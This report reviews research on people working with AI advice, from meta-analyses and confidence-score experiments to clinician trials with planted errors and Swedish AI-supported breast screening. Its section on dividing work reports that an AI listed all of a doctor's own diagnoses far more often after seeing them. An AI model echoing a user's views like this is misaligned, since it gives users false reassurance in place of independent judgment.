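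An effect size puts results from different tasks on one scale. This analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about 6 points, which would lift an average person above roughly 74% of people working without AI.

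However, pairs scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone, or about 2 points lower on the same assumption. The table breaks down this second comparison.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair compared with the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI more accurate alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person more accurate alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
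| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

Results in the data differ most by whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 points, but they would have gained 18 by always following the AI. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

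Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. This is plausible, but a stronger AI is also harder to beat even if people judge its advice equally well. To separate these explanations, researchers would need relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each experiment, but the meta-analysis used average scores.

Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, gave better results than choosing from a set of options or estimating a number. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is not, and it is based on only 34 effect sizes.

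Results varied widely around these averages. The analysis attributes almost 98% of the spread in the second comparison to something other than sampling error. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) reports 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. The pair did better than the better of the two alone in 140 of them and worse in 175. A hospital or bank can therefore learn little from the average of −0.23 about how a particular tool will perform. The gain over people alone may also be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that often arises when disappointing small studies go unpublished.

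### From older classifiers to generative AI

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the 106 experiments predate frontier language models and that many used simple classifiers. Researchers faked the AI's advice in 65 of the 370 comparisons. Results may have improved over time. The average shortfall was 0.56 in papers from 2020 and 0.47 in those from 2021, and papers from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction.

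That improvement has not continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis on an almost entirely new set of experiments, all with generative models. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but they scored 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) below the better of the person alone or the AI alone. Removing outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

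AI agents did nearly all the work for this second analysis, from screening 15,495 records to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company then rechecked samples of 30 papers. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. The human checks were small, and the researchers did them themselves. A more serious weakness in the experiments is that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. Most published work on generative AI therefore shows that people do better with the tool, but not whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

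Both analyses provide some evidence for dividing a task between people and AI. The first found only three experiments that divided the task in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI that assessed patients' rehabilitation exercises. Together they reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified the images it predicted it would classify better than a person and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, which scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries people wrote unaided scored 5.8. AutoAnalysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting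 for the number of tests.

### Explanations

Much of the research tests whether people judge AI advice better when the screen shows different information. The most common addition is an explanation, such as a list of the features that influenced the AI or a few similar past examples. People who can see the AI's reasoning should notice when that reasoning is bad.

On average, explanations made no difference in the older experiments. Pairs fell short of the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them. Raees and Papangelis reach a similar conclusion about feature lists and examples, and note that researchers have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. An explanation can sound convincing when the answer is wrong, or be faulty when the answer is right. Raees and Papangelis also list some successes, including deductive explanations,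 which reason from a rule to a conclusion.

AutoAnalysis is compatible with this finding, although it reports larger gains over people alone in experiments with explanations. In the decision tasks it covers, the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so explanations could raise people's scores by making them follow the AI more often, without making them better at judging its advice.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that one reason explanations so often fail is that participants have little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases without practice, and participants never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that revealed the right answer after each case.

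Where people received explanations but no such feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below the better of the two (−0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback may plausibly help because people cannot learn which explanations accompany wrong answers without learning which answers were wrong. The evidence is still thin, since only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback. None of the 74 papers randomly varied feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

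### Accuracy figures and confidence scores

A simpler approach is to tell people how accurate the AI is. An overall figure can correct a badly mistaken impression of a tool, but it is the same for every case, so knowing that an AI is right 66% of the time does not help people work out which third of its answers to reject. The AI's accuracy on similar cases is more useful, if its errors cluster in types of case that people or software can recognise. Cabrera and colleagues gave some participants this kind of information.

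A confidence score applies to a single case. It is useful to the extent that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, but its score doesn't help people decide which of its answers to trust. Li and Steyvers measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. They assigned each participant in the dots experiment to one of five simulated AIs.

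| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people ended up only slightly more accurate than the AI, even though they learned the right colour after every trial and so could work out how accurate it was overall. When its confidence was highly informative, people reached 78% with an equally accurate AI, well above what either achieved alone.

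In the last row, an AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time, because people could tell when to ignore it. They also used the signal well. If they had followed the 66% AI in the fourth row whenever it was right and kept their own answer otherwise, they would have been right about 84% of the time (66% + 34% × 53%), assuming their errors were unrelated to the AI's. The equivalent figure for the 55% AI is 81%.

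This is the clearest success among the changes to the interface, with random assignment and a steady rise across the first four groups. But each group had only 21 to 23 people, and the conditions were favourable, because the experimenters generated the confidence scores and participants had 100 trials with immediate feedback to learn what the scores meant. Confidence scores from real models may be less informative. In the first meta-analysis, pairs that saw a confidence score fell short by 0.12 and those that did not by 0.29, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages combine scores that track correctness with scores that hardly do, which may be why the analysis found no clear benefit. Raees and Papangelis also cite an experiment in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on how appropriately people relied on it.

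### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach changes what the person does rather than the advice. "Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by requiring them to commit to their own first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few interventions that improved reliance. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance in decisions about nutrition. Asking a second adviser for an opinion also helped in some experiments.

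In the standard experiment, everyone answers once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. If committing to a first answer makes people more careful or more stubborn, most laboratory measurements of reliance include that effect. They may therefore understate how readily people accept advice from a tool that shows its answer immediately. Answering first also does not guarantee independent judgment, as an experiment on much harder questions shows.

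### Judging an AI's answers with the AI's help

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to judge a language model's answers on subjects they knew little about. The researchers were interested in scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to check AI systems more capable than themselves. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

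In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. Half of them then read two arguments written by an early version of GPT-3.5, one for each option. All participants then chatted freely with the model and could revise their answer. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

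Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, but the model alone scored 75%. Participants scored lower than the model because they rejected good answers. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants still got 72 of these right. But their overall score implies that they got about 100 questions wrong on which the model was right. Human scrutiny contributed little to 20 of the 72 successes, because the model supported the right answer during the chat after choosing the wrong one earlier. In 40 of the 72, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them.

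People moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would have moved to about 82% on average when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the shift towards wrong answers was still large, even though everyone had answered before seeing the model's answer.

Reading arguments for both sides made people more sceptical in general. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate when the model was wrong. But overall, those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, and in the planned test the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. Those who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Offering a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy made no detectable difference.

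In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online, some with guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The paper's title refers to confirmation bias, which means favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. The term fits this study better than the first, because people who look for evidence after reading an answer may well favour evidence that supports it. In the first study, deferring to the model was often sensible. A participant who was right 55% of the time alone and knew that the model was usually right would have done best to follow it every time. The study had no group that questioned the model without knowing which answer it favoured, so we cannot tell how much of the deference was bias.

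Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that some of the original gains may have come from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy helps only while people know things the model does not, which happens less often as models improve.

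### From the laboratory to real decisions

Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and almost half set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. This could bias the results in either direction, because a crowd worker who does not know the subject has little basis for overruling an AI but also has no professional pride in her first answer. AutoAnalysis found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants.

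Laboratory experiments also have low stakes. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer is worth the effort of checking, for example when writing an email to their boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet. A participant who accepts a wrong label for a bird loses nothing, so experiments may overstate how carelessly people would treat advice about a patient or a loan. But experiments also leave out the time pressure, interruptions and fatigue that might make people more careless at work.

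Most measures of reliance were designed for questions with one right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. They work poorly when an AI drafts a treatment plan that is partly correct. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how to measure reliance on partly correct output, although it is now a common form of AI help.

Because sessions are short, researchers also have to study AIs that fail often. If an AI is right 98% of the time and its errors fall at random, more than half of the people who judge 30 cases with it will never see it make a mistake. Researchers need mistakes to measure how people respond to them, so the AI's accuracy was 66% or less in the dots experiment and 75% in the questions on law and medicine. People who see an error in every third or fourth case have good reason to stay alert, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how someone would respond to the first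 serious error from a tool that had been reliable for a year.

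## Simulated cases: doctors given sound and faulty AI advice

To study how doctors use AI advice in their own field, researchers give them written descriptions of patients, called vignettes, and ask for a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Experiments with crowd workers and coloured dots provide little evidence about this. The cases often come from real patients whose illness eventually became clear, so the researchers know the right answer, which doctors in a clinic may learn late or never. Every doctor sees the same cases, so no group can score worse because it got harder ones. Since nobody will be treated based on the answers, researchers can deliberately put errors in the AI's advice, which would be indefensible in a clinic.

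### GPT-4 and later models

The best-known study of this kind is now mostly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them.

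For each case, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final choice and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

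GPT-4's 92% score comes from only three runs through the six cases, and the confidence interval for the model's lead over doctors working without it is 2 to 30 points. Much of the score came from writing down the relevant findings, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 got 92% of the diagnoses right. A language model lists findings quickly and at length, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut the list short.

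Still, the doctors with GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, although it scored highly. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted it badly, and only 8 of the 50 used such a model every week. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that they may have clung to their first ideas and dismissed suggestions that contradicted them, but notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

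Later trials had more favorable results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on five cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* found a much larger gain in a trial in Pakistan that 58 doctors completed. Doctors with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. Both groups had been trained to use language models, so the trial measured the effect of access to a model on trained doctors. They also had more room to improve than the American doctors, who scored 74% without a model on a similar kind of test.

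A meta-analysis found an average gain much closer to the American results. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found an effect size of 0.20. The 2026 update, reported in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), covers 42 studies published up to June and found an effect size of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). An effect of 0.22 would lift an average doctor above about 59% of doctors working without a model. It is less than half the 0.53 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for generative AI across all kinds of tasks. The estimate barely changed even though the number of studies nearly tripled and the models improved a great deal, but many of the newer papers probably still tested old models. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations, and the results varied widely between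 specialties and between models.

### Certified software that saved time

A general chatbot may be the wrong tool for a doctor. Prof. Valmed is a language model built for medical use, and since March 2025 it has had the CE mark that allows its sale for that purpose in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which Knitza and colleagues asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three patients taken from published case reports. All three patients had uncommon inflammatory diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. Each doctor gave an initial diagnosis, consulted either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources, and then gave a second diagnosis.

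According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary searching. Without the comparison group, readers would have attributed the 11-point gain to the software, although doctors could have got it from a search engine. Doctors who used the software were faster, taking 94 seconds per case on average, compared with 206 for the others.

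If accuracy really is unchanged, saving nearly two minutes per case is worthwhile. More worryingly, doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Before using Prof. Valmed, they were on average 39% confident and 22% accurate. Afterwards they were 57% confident and 33% accurate, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. About two-thirds called the software trustworthy and more than 80% said they would use it again, although the software alone also put the right diagnosis first only 33.3% of the time. They rated it easy to use, which may have shaped their opinion of it more than its accuracy did. The test covered only three rare diseases, though, and the software may do much better on common ones.

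### Planted errors

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues controlled when the AI was wrong, unlike the researchers in the trials above. They showed 457 US clinicians nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two vignettes came without AI, as a baseline. In others, the AI's predictions were either sound or systematically biased. Sound predictions with explanations raised accuracy 4.4 percentage points above the baseline, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3.

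The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction. When the model was biased, they could highlight something plainly irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who read the image correctly had enough information to reject the prediction, yet the explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy. Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI. Highlighting the areas the AI had used raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

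At the rates in Jabbour's study, AI advice would improve clinicians' accuracy overall as long as fewer than about 28 in 100 predictions were biased. At that level, 72 gains of 4.4 points roughly cancel 28 losses of 11.3. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool with that much bias, but they would not see it in their average results if it were concentrated in particular patients, such as those over 80, as bias of this kind is.

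Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still did worse when some of its advice was faulty. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received only sound advice. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. Since half of the recommendations in the first group were sound, the loss on the faulty ones was presumably about twice as large.

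*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead, citing an electrical test of her muscles. That test was not in the case, so a doctor could have caught the error by looking for the result.

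Many doctors evidently caught the errors or reached their own answer regardless. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors in the group given some faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If about half the cases they completed came with faulty advice, a perfect record on the other half would account for only 50 of those 76 percentage points, so they must have been right in at least half of the cases with faulty advice.

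The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. In the other Pakistani trial, trained doctors without AI scored 42.6%, compared with 73.3% in this trial, though the cases may have been different. Because every doctor took the course, nobody knows how much further their scores would have fallen without it.

A warning attached to each recommendation seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 trial, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who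 saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

This fits the experiment with falling dots, in which people did best when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But the planted errors make the traffic light look better than it might be in practice. The researchers wrote them into one model's advice, so the three models that rated it were unlikely to share them. When ChatGPT gets a hard case wrong on its own, the other models may well get it wrong too.

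### Wrong labels and 60 recoveries

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that an AI is wrong when they can see how their patients fare. It reports two online experiments with an invented disease and an invented drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

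| Experiment and AI label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Patients given the drug | Doctors' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels seemed correct partly because they influenced who got the drug. Doctors gave it to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. Someone who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would have thought the AI was right. This can't explain the results of the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Doctors left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive"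 patients untreated on average, which gave them a fair chance to see that patients recovered just as often without it.

It is less clear how much doctors followed the wrong labels because they came from an AI. No group saw the same labels attributed to a human expert, and no group worked without labels. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public, in experiments that did not present the labels as AI-generated. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human specialist. Doctors might follow a wrong label from any source that seems competent.

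Deferring was also reasonable at first, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no particular reason to doubt the labels. The final ratings are harder to justify, because by then each doctor had seen 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not follow its labels detectably more often.

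### How strong AI alone has become

GPT-4's lead over the doctors, which Goh and colleagues called unexpected, would no longer be surprising. In Microsoft's 2026 diagnostic system, one AI, the orchestrator, simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

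The comparison is impressive, but its conditions are very different from those of ordinary general practice. A generalist would often refer such a patient to a specialist, so a hospital team would be a more natural comparison for the system. Complex cases also leave out the many people with minor complaints, for whom the main danger is too much testing. In a simulation, someone has already recorded the findings accurately, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Comparing the system with unaided doctors also does not show how well doctors would do with its help.

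Strong results from one system do not mean every similarly labeled product will do well, as Prof. Valmed's 33.3% shows. Researchers at Mass General Brigham found that general chatbots were still weak at listing a patient's possible diagnoses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, so the chatbots in daily use may do better.

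### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that doctors and AI should mostly stop judging the same cases together. When both judge every case, the doctor spends time repeating the AI's work, rejects some of its correct advice and accepts some that is wrong. Rajpurkar and Topol would rather give doctors and AI separate parts of the job. An AI might assemble the patient's history before the doctor decides, or a doctor might examine the patient and leave the analysis to the AI. The AI could also handle straightforward cases alone and send the rest to a doctor.

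Three of the trials above scored the AI alone in addition to the doctors, and their results support the complaint about joint judgment. The first two rows show reasoning scores, and the last shows the share of correct diagnoses.

| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 US doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 58 trained doctors in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
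| 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

None of the three shows complementarity. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that also found no advantage for doctors and AI together over AI alone. However, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, reports that students using a language model outscored the model itself, though they took longer than students without it. Campagner and colleagues also found complementarity in three of the seven diagnostic studies they analysed.

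Joint judgment often disappoints. This doesn't prove that dividing the work is better, but Goh's trial contains some indirect evidence that it might be. Before GPT-4 saw a case, human clinicians had examined the patient, ordered the tests, chosen the relevant facts and summarised them. GPT-4's 92% score therefore reflects people gathering the information and the AI analysing it, one of the divisions Rajpurkar and Topol propose. The score doesn't support leaving the doctor out, and Goh and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

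Changing only the order of work has made less difference. Bihorac describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 US doctors averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. The order did affect the AI's answers, which included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges examined when it had already seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. A doctor who is reassured when the AI agrees with her after seeing her list may therefore be seeing her own opinion repeated. In another experiment, 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI adviser became steadily less reliable, and committing to their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. In both experiments the doctor and the AI judged the same cases, so neither properly tested separate roles.

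The most direct evidence on dividing whole cases between physicians and AI comes from chest X-rays. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study, tested how well each detected signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Physicians were right 80.8% of the time and the AI 84.7%. When the AI read first and passed the X-rays it was unsure about to a physician, accuracy was 86.9%. When the physician read first and consulted the AI only if unsure, it was 82.4%. The best result falls inside the AI's own margin of error (80.6% to 88.7%), so the advantage over the AI alone may be chance. It is more certain that having the AI read first saves physicians time, because they no longer have to read every image.

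The planted-error trials offer evidence both for and against letting AI handle some cases alone. Doctors accepted so many wrong suggestions that their review is an unreliable safeguard, which favours letting it do so. Yet Qazi's doctors were right in at least half of the cases with faulty advice, and if the AI had handled those cases alone, nobody would have corrected its errors. As with any deferral system, much depends on whether the AI passes on the cases it would get wrong, and a model that has learned to treat fragile bones as a sign of lung disease might not. Vignettes cannot be used to measure how common such errors are, because the researchers decide how many to plant. Measuring this requires trials with real patients, such as those in Swedish breast screening and Kenyan primary care.

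## Randomised trials in clinics, screening programmes and courts

Researchers who test an AI tool on real people have to decide what to measure, because a sound decision does not always lead to a good outcome. A patient can recover after a doctor prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, or die of a serious infection despite correct treatment. Process measures record whether the decision was sound, for example whether the diagnosis fitted the symptoms, while outcome measures record whether the person fared better, such as whether he was well two weeks later.

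Trials need far fewer people to detect a change in process, such as fewer treatment errors, than a change in outcomes, such as fewer treatment failures. Suppose half of all visits to a clinic involve a treatment error, a tool prevents 7 errors per 100 visits, and one error in 20 makes the treatment fail. Reviewers would need to read about 1,600 records for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in errors. The tool would prevent only 3.5 treatment failures per 1,000 visits. If 30 visits per 1,000 end in treatment failure without the tool, a trial would need about 70,000 patients for the same chance of detecting that reduction.

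A process measure is limited by who judges the decision and what they can see. Reviewers usually see only the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the record without improving the care. Both kinds of measure also need a fair comparison. Clinics that choose to use AI may already be better run than others, so the strongest trials randomise who gets it.

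### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

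In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program named Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they read the scan first unaided and then again with the program's marks on suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan and the AI analysed none. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, so the two opinions were not independent.

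*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers each method found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results, adding the cancers each method had missed. In the table, false alarms are recalls minus detected cancers, and the numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

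| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the AI. A drop of about this size was almost certain from the start, because nine-tenths of the scans got one reading and the rest got two, an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. Nobody knew beforehand whether fewer readings would mean more missed cancers.

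Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and raised hardly any more false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups.

Finding more cancers is still a process measure, because it helps women only if earlier treatment helps them. The trial's main measure, the rate of interval cancers, was closer to an outcome. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and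 colleagues report these differences only as descriptive results.

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening caught, which for the AI group was 338 out of 420 (338 found at screening plus 82 interval cancers). It can rise because screening misses fewer dangerous cancers or because it finds more cancers of any kind. Most of the rise here came from the extra cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

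Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Some of these may be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up ended. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, takes this as a sign of real benefit. But harmless cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast. Later screening rounds would give better evidence, because a cancer that the AI helped to find early cannot be found again in the next round. The published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

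### Proving that a method is no worse

Most trials test whether two treatments differ. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new method is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20% more interval cancers. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed.

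The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they do not prove that the AI prevents them. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%, treating the middle of that range as an established effect.

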